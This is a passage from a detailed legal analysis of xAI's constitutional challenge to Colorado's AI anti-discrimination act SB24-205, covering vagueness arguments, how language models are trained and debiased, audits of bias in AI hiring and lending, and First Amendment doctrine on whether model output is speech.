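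xAI's question about a "credible report" rests partly on an omission. xAI asks whether a single consumer's report would be enough to trigger the duty to warn the Attorney General, and if not, how many it would take. As the Colorado General Assembly wrote the provision, the report had to come from a deployer, so complaints from consumers would not have triggered this part of the duty at all. They might have led xAI to run tests, and the results could have triggered the separate duty to report what its own testing revealed. What made a deployer's report credible is still open, though juries and officials judge credibility all the time.

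xAI also asks how "high-level" a summary of training data had to be, and how "general" a general statement of uses. This is the sort of question that rules can settle, as a draft for the replacement law illustrates. SB 26-189 also requires a general statement of uses from developers. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, the developer would have to list the types of consequential decision for which the system is intended and those for which it is not. The description of the training data would have to identify sensitive and biometric data. It would also have to give deployers "a meaningful understanding" of the data, which only replaces one soft phrase with another.

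xAI argues that the power to make rules is part of the problem, because the official who decides what the act means is also the only one who can enforce it. It warns that he could use the act against his political opponents. It gives no example, but it could hardly have one because the law had never been in force. Many regulators both write and enforce rules, and Weiser would have had to persuade a court before anyone paid a penalty. xAI's argument about timing is stronger. When it sued, the act was less than three months from taking effect and there were no final rules, so the promised clarity did not yet exist.

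xAI's strongest objection is to the phrase "historical discrimination" in the diversity exception. xAI asks how far back one must go, and whether the phrase covers only the treatment of African Americans arising from slavery or also discrimination against Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. Unlike "reasonable care," the phrase has no long history as a standard of conduct. An Attorney General could accept outreach to one group and reject outreach to another, and a court would find little in the text to help it review that choice.

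The phrase's lack of a definition has a limited effect, however, because the phrase belongs to an exception. It chiefly matters to companies that want to use the exception, and xAI does not claim to be one. A company could also avoid the historical question by relying on the exception's other purpose, increasing diversity, although xAI complains that the act does not define "diversity" either.

xAI also asks what the act meant by a "perceived" characteristic, and who has to do the perceiving. In ordinary discrimination law the answer is usually the person who discriminates: an employer who turns someone away for seeming to be Muslim cannot escape by proving that the applicant was Christian. Software does not perceive people in that sense, but a hiring tool may infer ethnicity from a surname, and the term fits that situation tolerably well.

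### The clerkship spreadsheet

The definition of "substantial factor" is more troublesome, as an example from xAI shows. Judges use AI to make a spreadsheet of applicants for clerkships, which are junior jobs assisting a judge, listing each applicant's name, law school, graduation year and grade average. xAI argues that this is "content" the judges would use "as a basis" for hiring, so the AI system was a substantial factor even though nothing it did could have introduced bias. xAI uses the example in its first speech claim to show that the act reached too far, but it is also a good test of whether the act was clear.

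The first step of the Colorado General Assembly's definition requires that the AI's output be capable of altering the outcome. Suppose 200 people apply and the AI copies their grades correctly. A candidate's 3.9 average might alter the outcome, but it was already in the application. If the AI miscopied it as 3.6, or dropped a row, that error could make someone miss out on an interview. So even the first step is unclear, because "capable of altering" could refer to what the system normally does or to what it might do when it fails.

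The second step is the clause on "any use" of AI to generate content. If this clause illustrates the first step, the content must still be capable of altering the outcome, and an accurate table is arguably not covered. If the clause stands on its own, the table is covered. xAI quotes only the second step, which makes its reading look like the only one available. The first, narrower reading has the advantage of giving effect to the word "substantial".

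The exclusion for "a narrow procedural task" seems to have covered the table, since copying grades into columns is narrow and procedural. Unlike the exclusions for chatbots and spreadsheets, this one applied even when the system was a substantial factor. A program that only filled in such tables would therefore have been exempt. Grok does more than that, and the act does not make clear whether a general-purpose model qualified when a customer used it only for such a task.

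If the judges instead ask Grok to rank the 200 applicants and read only the top 20 files, its output can clearly alter the outcome. The act covered that use, assuming that a court can be a "person doing business" in Colorado, which is itself uncertain. The definition was thus clear in some cases and unclear in others, which is normal in legislation and rarely enough to defeat a law. In SB 26-189 the Colorado General Assembly removed much of the uncertainty by excluding tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. That change may suggest that the older wording needed repair, but it does not show that the wording was unconstitutional.

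xAI also tends to treat breadth as vagueness. It complains that the definition is so amorphous that it takes in virtually all uses of AI. If it really did cover virtually all of them, a developer would know where it stood. That would be a reason to call the act excessive, an argument that xAI makes under the First Amendment.

### Does speech require more precision?

xAI's answer to the lenient standard for business rules is that SB24-205 regulated speech. Courts do read vague laws more strictly when speech is at stake, because people who are unsure where the line is will keep well away from it and leave lawful things unsaid. xAI quotes *NAACP v. Button* (1963), which demands "narrow specificity" from such laws. It also relies on *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), in which the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters because the regulator had not warned them that it would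 punish isolated swearing and brief nudity.

Count V therefore depends heavily on Count I. If building Grok is protected expression and the duty of care restricts it, the leniency allowed by *Flipside* largely disappears, and a court may well find phrases such as "historical discrimination" too vague. If the act regulated a product that people use to make decisions, the ordinary standard applies and most of xAI's listed objections fail. Even the stricter standard permits some general wording. *Grayned* upheld a generally worded ordinance in a case that arose from a demonstration outside a school. *Fox* fits less well because it concerned penalties for past broadcasts, whereas xAI sued before any enforcement, while the Attorney General could still issue guidance.

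### Plainly covered by an unclear law?

To establish standing, xAI asserts without qualification that Grok "is" a high-risk system and that the act directly regulates the company. But in Count V it argues that the definition of a high-risk system is too vague to understand. This contradiction hardly affects xAI's standing, because federal procedural rules allow inconsistent claims and *Driehaus* requires only that the law arguably apply. xAI could have avoided the contradiction by calling Grok "arguably" high-risk, and it could still amend its complaint to say so.

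It does more harm to Count V. *Flipside* also established that a plaintiff whose own conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that the law is vague as applied to others. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court followed that rule even where the conduct was speech. By xAI's own account, the law covers a company that sells Grok for use in medical or lending decisions, so xAI is poorly placed to argue that the law is vague as applied to judges who use spreadsheets. This weakens its attack on "substantial factor" and "high-risk", but not its attack on "reasonable care", "credible report" and "high-level", because a company can know that a law applies to it without knowing what the law requires.

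Colorado would also risk weakening its own case if it argued that xAI lacked standing because the act didn't cover Grok. That argument would imply that a large AI developer and its lawyers had misread the act's central definition, which xAI could use as strong evidence of vagueness. It would be safer for the state to accept that the act covered at least some of xAI's business products and defend the act's wording.

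## Would complying have meant changing how Grok is built?

The first of xAI's two speech claims depends on its argument that "every technique" for meeting the duty of care would alter Grok's training data, its internal decision-making or its fine-tuning. If that is right, Colorado could not have enforced the duty without making xAI change how it built Grok, and xAI regards those design choices as protected expression. If a developer could instead have met the duty by testing its model, warning customers and limiting what they used it for, the claim is much weaker.

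One paragraph earlier in its complaint, xAI makes a looser claim, that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining" Grok, and gives extra guardrails as an example. This claim is easier to defend because a company can constrain a model without changing its training.

### How a developer shapes a model

A developer first chooses which text sources to include and which low-quality material to leave out. In pretraining, the model then learns to predict the missing last token of a sequence (a token is a word, part of a word or a character). xAI's example is "We saw the Golden Gate Bridge on our trip to San Francisco". If the model predicts "Jose" after "San", the training process adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make "Francisco" more likely next time. After a vast number of such corrections, the developer has a foundation model, or base model,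 which handles language well but may invent facts or ignore instructions.

Fine-tuning trains this model further on smaller, more carefully chosen material. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts paired with good answers, so someone has to decide what a good answer is, such as whether a reply to a hard legal question should cite every relevant case or only the main ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, people or a second model rank them using rules the developer writes, and training rewards the better ones. xAI points out that one company might reward bluntness on political topics while another penalises anything that seems insensitive.

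After training, a developer can still change what users see without changing the model's weights. A system prompt gives the model instructions before every query, for instance about tone or political neutrality. An output filter checks an answer before the user gets it, and might block directions for making a bomb. xAI describes both tools in its own account of how models work, yet neither fits its statement about "every technique".

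xAI illustrates fine-tuning with an example about two basketball players. In the foundation model, the link between "basketball" and Nikola Jokić of the Denver Nuggets has a weight of 0.6, the link for Shai Gilgeous-Alexander of Oklahoma City has a weight of 0.3, and the model names Jokić as the best player. A developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Nuggets then trains the model on data that favour Gilgeous-Alexander. This raises the weight of Gilgeous-Alexander's link to 0.9 and changes the model's answer.

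xAI is right that fine-tuning can change a model's opinion while the facts about basketball stay the same. But a language model spreads the link between a player and a sport over a great many weights, rather than storing it in one, and each of those weights also affects other answers. The model also calculates probabilities for the next token from the whole question, rather than simply picking the name with the higher number, so "best player" and "best passer" may bring up different names. xAI calls its example simplified, but the simplification helps its case by making each answer look like a setting that somebody chose.

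Training often produces results that nobody seems to have chosen. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They asked each version for a story about a person with a given occupation and level of education, and recorded the character's gender. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.3 times as high after supervised fine-tuning as in the base model, and 3.1 times as high after the final round of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning texts do not explain the shift, since female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and most of the 15 occupations appeared there mainly in connection with men.

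### What the comparisons with other chatbots show

xAI compares Grok with its rivals to show that developers' values come through in the answers. Its best evidence concerns its own product. The public system prompts for Grok 4.1 instruct the model to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. These are plainly editorial instructions. They are also a few lines of English that xAI can rewrite without retraining anything, so they support the idea that xAI makes editorial choices but not the idea that changing Grok's behaviour means rebuilding it.

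xAI's examples about competitors are of mixed quality. It says that its competitors favour politically correct answers, but also mentions that Anthropic revised the system prompts of its Claude models in November 2025 after complaints that Claude was too liberal. That revision was a move towards the neutrality xAI says it wants.

Google's Gemini is a better example. In early 2024 it drew popes, Vikings, America's Founding Fathers and German soldiers of the 1940s as people of various ethnicities and genders. Google's attempt to make images more diverse had apparently made some of them inaccurate, which is the kind of overcorrection xAI fears. But Google did this without any law like Colorado's, and the images weren't used to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a mortgage.

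xAI also cites a survey on gun control by John Lott's Crime Prevention Research Center, which covered 13 chatbots in December 2025 according to NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. In xAI's account, only Grok and one other system denied that a ban on guns or handguns had reduced murder rates in some countries. The survey's 2024 round scored answers from zero for liberal to four for conservative, as the gun-rights website Bearing Arms reported in *AI Chatbots Becoming Increasingly Anti-Gun* (2024). A scale like that measures how closely an answer matches a political position, not whether it is true. Grok has not been consistent on the subject either. In Bearing Arms' *Anti-Gun Bias in Chatbots a Case of Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2025), Lott complained that Grok had told a user that more guns correlate with more firearm homicides and violent crime.

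xAI's weakest comparison relies on a riddle. A blogger told four chatbots that the petrol station was 100 feet away and asked whether to walk or drive there to get petrol for the car. Grok answered "drive" and the others answered "walk", some adding that walking saves fuel. xAI infers "some form of eco-bias", but a simpler explanation is that they overlooked the need to have the car at the pump. When Opper, a website that puts one question to several models, asked nearly the same thing, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast both chose to drive. On a similar Opper question about a car wash 50 metres away, Grok 4.3 answered "walk" and GPT-5.5 answered "drive". MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* also lists Grok among the chatbots that got the car wash question wrong. Those mistakes would be poor evidence that Grok has an eco-bias, and the same reasoning applies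 to the other chatbots.

xAI's most serious example comes from China. The company cites press reports that developers there remove problematic material from training data and keep databases of sensitive keywords, and that DeepSeek's model either refuses to discuss Taiwan and Tiananmen Square or repeats the official line on them. This example shows how a government's message can get into a model, but SB24-205 did not prescribe an answer on any subject.

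Broader tests support xAI's point that chatbots differ politically, but their results for Grok conflict. The think tank Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes and singled out Grok as a noticeable exception in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. The Washington Post found in 2026 that even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average, according to the version of its article that appeared in Jewish World Review as *AI politically biased*. Answers to political questions are also a poor guide to how a model treats a job applicant, which is what the act was about.

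### Testing the premise against xAI's own sources

To support its claim about "every technique", xAI cites *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues. The survey sorts methods of reducing bias by the stage at which they intervene, from preparing the input to rewriting the finished output. Some of the methods xAI lists change the model. One adds "she worked as an engineer" to a training set that contains "he worked as an engineer", and another suppresses the parts of a model that contribute most to biased answers. But xAI's list also includes a paper that involved no retraining.

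In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), a team at Anthropic tested Claude 2.0, a model now long out of date. They used a language model to help write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as approving a mortgage, granting parole or making a job offer, in which "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They then varied the person's age (nine values), gender (three) and race (five), which gave 70 × 9 × 3 × 5 = 9,450 questions.

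Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white over an otherwise identical white man, and it disfavoured people over 60. The racial effects shrank when the question gave a name instead of stating the person's race. The team scored each effect as the difference in the log-odds of a "yes" compared with a 60-year-old white man. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of 1 means that if he had a 50% chance of a "yes", the other person would have a 73% chance.

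They then added a few sentences to the questions. One version told Claude that the law forbade it to consider protected characteristics; another asked it to imagine a profile with those characteristics removed. Both lowered the average score to about 0.15, equivalent to moving from 50% to 54%, and the answers still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones. The sentences went at the end of the user's question, although xAI describes this as modifying "system prompts". A bank or an employer could add them without the developer's help.

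The best support for xAI's premise is that prompts against discrimination work much less well in realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several models real IT résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and told the models in four different ways not to discriminate. The instructions worked on the bare task. But when the researchers added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing names would not have solved the problem, because the models also reacted to an affiliation with a historically Black college.

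Karvonen and Marks then intervened inside the open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about men and for texts about women, then used the difference to find a direction that tracks gender. As the model read a résumé, they shifted its activations to the midpoint along that direction, which largely removed the distinction between men and women. They did the same for race. The remaining gaps were always below 2.5 points and typically below 1. On a standard test of general knowledge, two of the models' scores fell by less than half a percent, and the Gemma-3 models' scores fell by between 1% and 3.7%.

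This method leaves the weights unchanged but alters the model's internal processing, so it comes close to what xAI describes. Presumably only xAI could apply it to a current version of Grok. A developer that saw prompts fail in its own tests might therefore have had to intervene inside the model to take reasonable care. But the edit removes the influence of an applicant's race and gender, and it is hard to see how ignoring them would make a résumé screener less truthful.

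Retraining does not guarantee improvement. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten open models before and after fine-tuning and similar later training. The finished models were better at matching candidates' skills to jobs, but they were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. In the Olmo models, supervised fine-tuning produced both the largest improvement in selection and the increase in age bias.

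### How biased is Grok?

How much xAI would have had to change depends partly on how Grok behaves now. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each, for real American job advertisements. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Grok 4.1 Fast called back about 58% of applicants and favoured Black names by 0.40 percentage points. It called back only one of the two applicants in 1,667 pairs, choosing the Black name in 881 and the white name in 786. That difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. The audit has no figure for Grok on gender.

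*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) found larger effects when seven models were allowed to explain their reasoning before deciding. Grok 4.1 Fast favoured Black-sounding names by about 3 points in hiring and women by about 2 in lending. It also mentioned demographics much more often than the other models did, including in 67.5% of its responses on one race-related test, against 6% for GPT-4.1. It counted demographics in a candidate's favour when assessing university applicants ("adds diversity value") but called them irrelevant in loan decisions. The study counted only biases that a model mostly left out of its stated reasons, so Grok was not necessarily neutral on the tests for which it has no figure.

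On these tests, Grok is biased in the same direction as most of its rivals, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's picture of a uniquely neutral model. The direction of the bias also weakens the allegation that compliance would have pushed Grok towards progressive views. SB24-205 protected people of any race or sex, so it would also have been algorithmic discrimination if Grok had unlawfully marked down a white man because of his race or sex. Correcting the biases found in these two studies would have meant favouring minorities and women less. However, both studies tested a model from November 2025, and xAI has since released newer versions. The direction of bias can also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites one test in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women, and another in which ChatGPT reproduced the male slant of certain job advertisements.

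### Measures that leave the model alone

A developer or its customers could reduce the risk of discrimination in several ways, and only some of them involve changing the trained model:

| Measure | Does it change the trained model? | Does it change Grok's answers? | Who can do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training data or fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, wherever that version runs | xAI |
| Editing activations | Not the weights, but the internal processing | Yes, where xAI switches it on | xAI |
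| System prompt or output filter | No | Yes, where it applies | xAI, or a customer in its own application |
| Instruction in the user's question | No | Only in that exchange | The customer |
| Removing names, adjusting cut-offs, human review | No | Only if the input changes | The customer |
| Testing and documentation | No | No | xAI |
| Contract terms and usage limits | No | No | xAI |

Contract terms could have limited much of xAI's duty under the law, which covered only a system's intended and contracted uses. xAI's own bans on high-stakes automated decisions required no change to Grok. Documentation would also have helped, because it counted toward the presumption that a developer had used reasonable care.

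xAI replies that the act's text implies changes to the model, because developers had to describe the measures they had taken to mitigate discrimination. But a duty to describe measures does not determine which ones to take. A developer could have listed its tests, its usage limits and its advice to customers to remove names from applications.

That would not always have been enough. Suppose xAI's tests showed that Grok approved one race's loan applications 10 percentage points more often than another's, and that a modest adjustment would close the gap. If xAI kept selling the model to lenders with only a warning, the Attorney General could argue that it had not taken reasonable care. xAI could avoid the adjustment by giving up lenders as customers. But a developer that wanted to stay in these markets would sometimes have had to change what its model produced there, so the looser version of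 xAI's premise is fairly sound. The developer could often have confined the change to products for hiring or lending. xAI's warning that users in general would receive only "government-approved, sanitized" answers goes well beyond that.

### When measures of fairness conflict

The selection-rate test described earlier is only one way to measure fairness, and a model can pass one test while failing another. Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and approves everyone with a high score. In both groups, 80% of people with high scores would repay a loan, as would 20% of those with low scores.

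| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores, approved | 70 | 30 |
| Of these, would repay | 56 | 24 |
| Low scores, refused | 30 | 70 |
| Of these, would repay | 6 | 14 |

By one standard the scores are fair, because a high score means the same in both groups. But group B's approval rate is only 0.43 times group A's, far below the federal guideline of 0.8. The lender also refuses 14 of the 38 people in group B who would have repaid (37%), compared with 6 of 62 in group A (10%). It could equalise the approval rates by approving 40 more people from group B, but only about 8 of them would repay. Then 32 of the group's 70 borrowers would repay (46%), compared with 80% in group A. No choice of cut-offs satisfies all these standards at once, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or groups that repay at the same rate.

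Studies of hiring show the same conflict. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general-purpose models, not including Grok, on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. The racial group with the lowest selection rate was selected between 0.64 and 0.81 times as often as the group with the highest, depending on the model, and eight of the nine models fell below 0.8. A model can treat two identical résumés alike, which is what Gao and colleagues tested, and still produce such gaps when real résumés differ.

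Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, a company that sells its own hiring model. They report that this model was more accurate and that its selection rates were nearly even across races, with a ratio of 0.957. They conclude that employers need not choose between accuracy and fairness. Their result shows that a specialised model can sometimes do better on both, but they have a commercial interest in that finding, and equal selection rates do not prove that a model judged each group equally well.

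SB24-205 did not say which measure a developer should use. This was a real difficulty for xAI, because choosing a measure means taking a view about what fairness requires. But the law required reasonable care, not a particular ratio, and a lender with the scores above might have had a lawful justification for the gap. A developer could have chosen a measure suited to the product, recorded why, and told its customers about the remaining gaps.

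The conflict also affects which remedies would work. If Grok marks people down because of their names, an instruction or an edit that makes it ignore names may fix the problem. But if it never sees a name and the gap comes from differences in the résumés themselves, telling it to ignore race will do little, and someone has to change which qualifications count and how much. The employer can often do that by rewriting the criteria it gives the model. If the criteria are instead built into the model's own judgement of a good candidate, xAI has to change them, and this is the strongest case for its premise that complying would have meant changing how Grok is built.

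## Is a duty to prevent discrimination a restriction on an AI developer's speech?

A company does not have a free-speech claim just because a law makes it change a product. Safety rules make carmakers redesign their brakes, for example, but no court would treat brakes as speech. In Count I, xAI therefore has to show that Grok's design or answers are protected expression and that SB24-205 restricted them as expression. xAI makes this argument alone, because the Justice Department's complaint relies only on equal protection (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

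The argument has five steps:

1. Designing and training a model is expression, much like designing a video game or curating a news feed.
2. The duty of care would have forced xAI to alter that expression.
3. Grok's users have their own right to receive its answers, whoever or whatever produced them.
4. The act singled out speech by subject and, through the diversity exception, by viewpoint.
5. Strict scrutiny therefore applies, and the act fails it because it covered too much, exempted too much and was unnecessary.

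Earlier cases, including several that xAI cites, supply a reply at each step.

### Is designing a model a form of expression?

xAI begins with analogies. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech and struck down a California ban on selling violent ones to minors. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Court compared Facebook's selection and ordering of posts to the work of an editor. A federal trial court in Delaware, in *Langdon v. Google* (2007), refused to make search engines rank a man's websites as he wished. If game designers, social networks and search engines all engage in speech, xAI reasons, so does a company that designs, trains and fine-tunes a language model.

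The comparison with editing fits some of what developers do. For example, xAI has to decide whether Grok should answer a question about climate change and wildfires from the evidence alone or with what xAI calls a politically correct narrative. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) also relies on *Moody* and treats the choice of training data, objectives and guardrails as expressive. EFF, a digital rights advocacy group, warns that people who picture a chatbot as a talking robot overlook the human choices behind its words.

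*Moody* settled less than this suggests. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the challenged laws covered. The majority also did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell a language model to remove "hateful" posts and let it work out which ones those are.

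xAI can answer that it has told Grok a good deal more than that. Its system prompts are human choices about what the answers should be like. But they do not account for results that nobody chose, such as the rising share of female characters in OLMo 3's stories. xAI also claims too much when it calls "every choice" in Grok's development an expressive act. The number of chips to use is a choice, and it expresses nothing. A court could accept that Grok's manner on political subjects is xAI's expression without deciding the same about the way it scores a nurse's job application.

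### When does an anti-discrimination law regulate speech?

For the second step, xAI relies on two cases in which the Supreme Court found that applying an anti-discrimination law violated the First Amendment. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Court held that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade include a gay group marching under its own banner. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. xAI argues that SB24-205 compels speech in the same way, by altering Grok's message to amplify Colorado's own views on fairness and equity.

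Both decisions left most anti-discrimination law intact. The Court said in *Hurley* that such laws do not generally violate the First Amendment, and objected only because Massachusetts had applied one to the content of a parade. In *303 Creative*, Colorado had conceded that the websites would be expressive, so the Court did not have to decide what counts as expression. Colorado is unlikely to concede that a credit score is expressive.

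The state's best general authority is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The law schools, which objected to the military's policy on gay people, argued that helping the recruiters would be compelled speech. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the law regulated what the schools did, and that any speech involved, such as an email announcing a recruiter's visit, was incidental. The Court gave the example of a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which regulates conduct even though it requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only."

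The Court repeated that example in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), though the outcome there was more favorable to xAI's position. Vermont had restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. The Court struck the law down and rejected the argument that the records were a mere commodity. xAI could argue that if a list of prescriptions can be speech, so can a score that a model computes from a résumé.

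The example of the sign also doesn't quite fit a developer, because the employer who takes it down does the hiring, whereas xAI supplies words to someone else who hires. A closer precedent is *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973). A newspaper sorted job advertisements into columns for "male interest" and "female interest", and defended the layout as editorial judgement. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the paper by five votes to four, because the columns helped employers to discriminate illegally. The majority added that its decision did not permit any restriction on the paper's own stories and commentary.

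xAI could distinguish that case. The newspaper's headings openly stated a preference for one sex, while Grok might disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The Court also decided the case before it gave commercial advertising much protection. Even so, it shows that a company can be answerable for words that help someone else to discriminate, and that a court can separate those words from the company's opinions.

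### What *Chiles v. Salazar* adds

Nine days before xAI sued, Colorado lost another speech case, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), in the Supreme Court. The state's ban on conversion therapy for minors forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the ban as it applied to those conversations. Weiser's office defended it as a rule about treatment, and therefore about conduct. Eight of the nine justices held that a state cannot turn talking into conduct by calling it a therapy. They also found that the ban favoured one viewpoint, since Chiles could support a client's gender transition but could not help a client who wanted to avoid one.

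xAI does not cite the decision in Count I, but any judge who ruled on that count would have to apply it. It narrows the room for the argument from *FAIR*. According to the Supreme Court, it is not enough that a law mostly regulates conduct and only sometimes reaches speech. The state must show either that it restricts speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, or that it restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message. A ban on outdoor fires meets the latter condition, even when it stops someone from burning a flag in protest.

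Parts of the decision help xAI considerably. The Court stressed that all Chiles does is speak, and xAI can point out that all Grok does for an employer is produce text. *SCOTUS to Colorado*, a commentary by the internet trade group NetChoice, reads the decision as a warning to governments not to relabel online speech as conduct.

The Supreme Court's treatment of malpractice is also awkward for Colorado. The state had compared its ban to malpractice law. The Court replied that a malpractice patient must prove that the doctor's breach of duty caused an injury, and that strict requirements of proof can leave speech some "breathing room". SB24-205 did not require proof of injury, so a careless developer could break it before anyone had suffered discrimination.

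A commentary on SCOTUSblog objects that a state should be able to prevent harm from professional speech without waiting for an injury and a lawsuit. SB24-205 rested on the same idea. It was also Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's main point in her dissent, but no other justice dissented.

Colorado's better argument is that SB24-205 meets the condition about unlawful conduct. Chiles's clients wanted to take steps that the state admitted were lawful. But a lender that refuses people because of their race breaks the law, and a score that causes the refusal is closely tied to that violation. How far this argument goes depends on what "unlawful" means in the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination. If the word limited the duty to discrimination that other laws already prohibited, the act restricted Grok's output only where that output risked causing an illegal result.

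Colorado's argument would still go further than the Supreme Court has gone. The Court illustrated the required link with speech that promotes the sale of contraband, and referred to unlawful conduct "like a traditional crime". Disparate impact is not a crime. A judge might accept the argument for a tool that deliberately marks people down by race but reject it for one that does so indirectly by penalizing gaps in employment.

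The decision does help the state defend the narrow reading itself. In *Chiles*, Colorado offered a narrower interpretation of its ban for the first time before the Supreme Court. The Court was not persuaded, partly because that interpretation would have made much of the ban's wording superfluous. With SB24-205, the broad reading creates this problem, because it would make the word "unlawful" superfluous.

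### Do users have a right to receive Grok's answers?

xAI has a separate argument that does not require it to be the speaker. The First Amendment also protects people who want to read or hear something. xAI cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a written request before they could receive communist propaganda by post from abroad. The foreign senders had no First Amendment rights, but the addressees did. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), a case about corporate spending on referendums, the Court added that the value of speech in informing the public does not depend on its source. On this view Grok's users have a claim even if Grok has no rights and nobody at xAI chose the words.

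Barthold and the free-speech group FIRE make the same argument. FIRE fears that the government would otherwise have almost unlimited power over what AI systems may tell people. It explains this concern in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known case on whether a chatbot's output is speech.

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become obsessed with one of its chatbot characters, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, held that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert those of young male customers. That ruling would help xAI assert the rights of Grok's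 users. But Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

Conway objected that the company relied on analogies. It compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, but did not explain why words strung together by a language model express anything. She thought the output resembled Barrett's example of a model left to determine what is hateful. xAI relies on analogies too, but it also describes the prompts, training examples and scoring rules its staff use to shape the answers.

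Garcia had argued that output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate. She drew on an appeals court decision that Blackie, a talking cat, had no free-speech rights of its own, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. *Lamont* partly undercuts this argument, because the addressees' rights did not depend on the senders having any. But people wrote the propaganda in *Lamont* and ran the companies in *Bellotti*, so neither case settles whether readers can claim a right to a text with no human author.

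*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says the ruling was mistaken. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls it a "punt", and the law professor Jane Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, also notes that Conway limited her refusal to that stage of the litigation. Two scholars writing on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for debate on constitutional law, take a middle position, that the First Amendment may protect AI output but not necessarily all of it.

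A Colorado judge would have few other rulings to follow. *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, a summary by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, contrasts Conway's ruling with a Georgia state court's, which suggested that chatbot output could be expressive. The parties in *Garcia* announced a settlement in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the question.

A judge could accept that Grok's output is speech and still give some of it less protection. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a builder was bankrupt. The Supreme Court treated the report as speech but gave it less protection than speech on public matters, because the report served only the private interests of the agency and its customers. A loan score is closer to that report than to the pamphlets in *Lamont*, because the lender buys it for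 its own use and the applicant may never see it.

xAI warns that users would lose "statistically accurate explanations" that might lead to bad outcomes for protected groups. But the act's clause on AI-generated content reached only content "concerning a consumer". If a student asks Grok why default rates differ between groups, the answer concerns no particular consumer and decides nothing.

### Did the act single out a subject or a viewpoint?

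SB24-205's duty applied when Grok helped decide on jobs, credit or housing, but not when it wrote code or predicted how proteins fold. xAI calls this a distinction by subject. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about a town's sign rules, laws that single out speech by subject face strict scrutiny. xAI adds that the Attorney General would have had to examine Grok's output to decide whether the company had complied.

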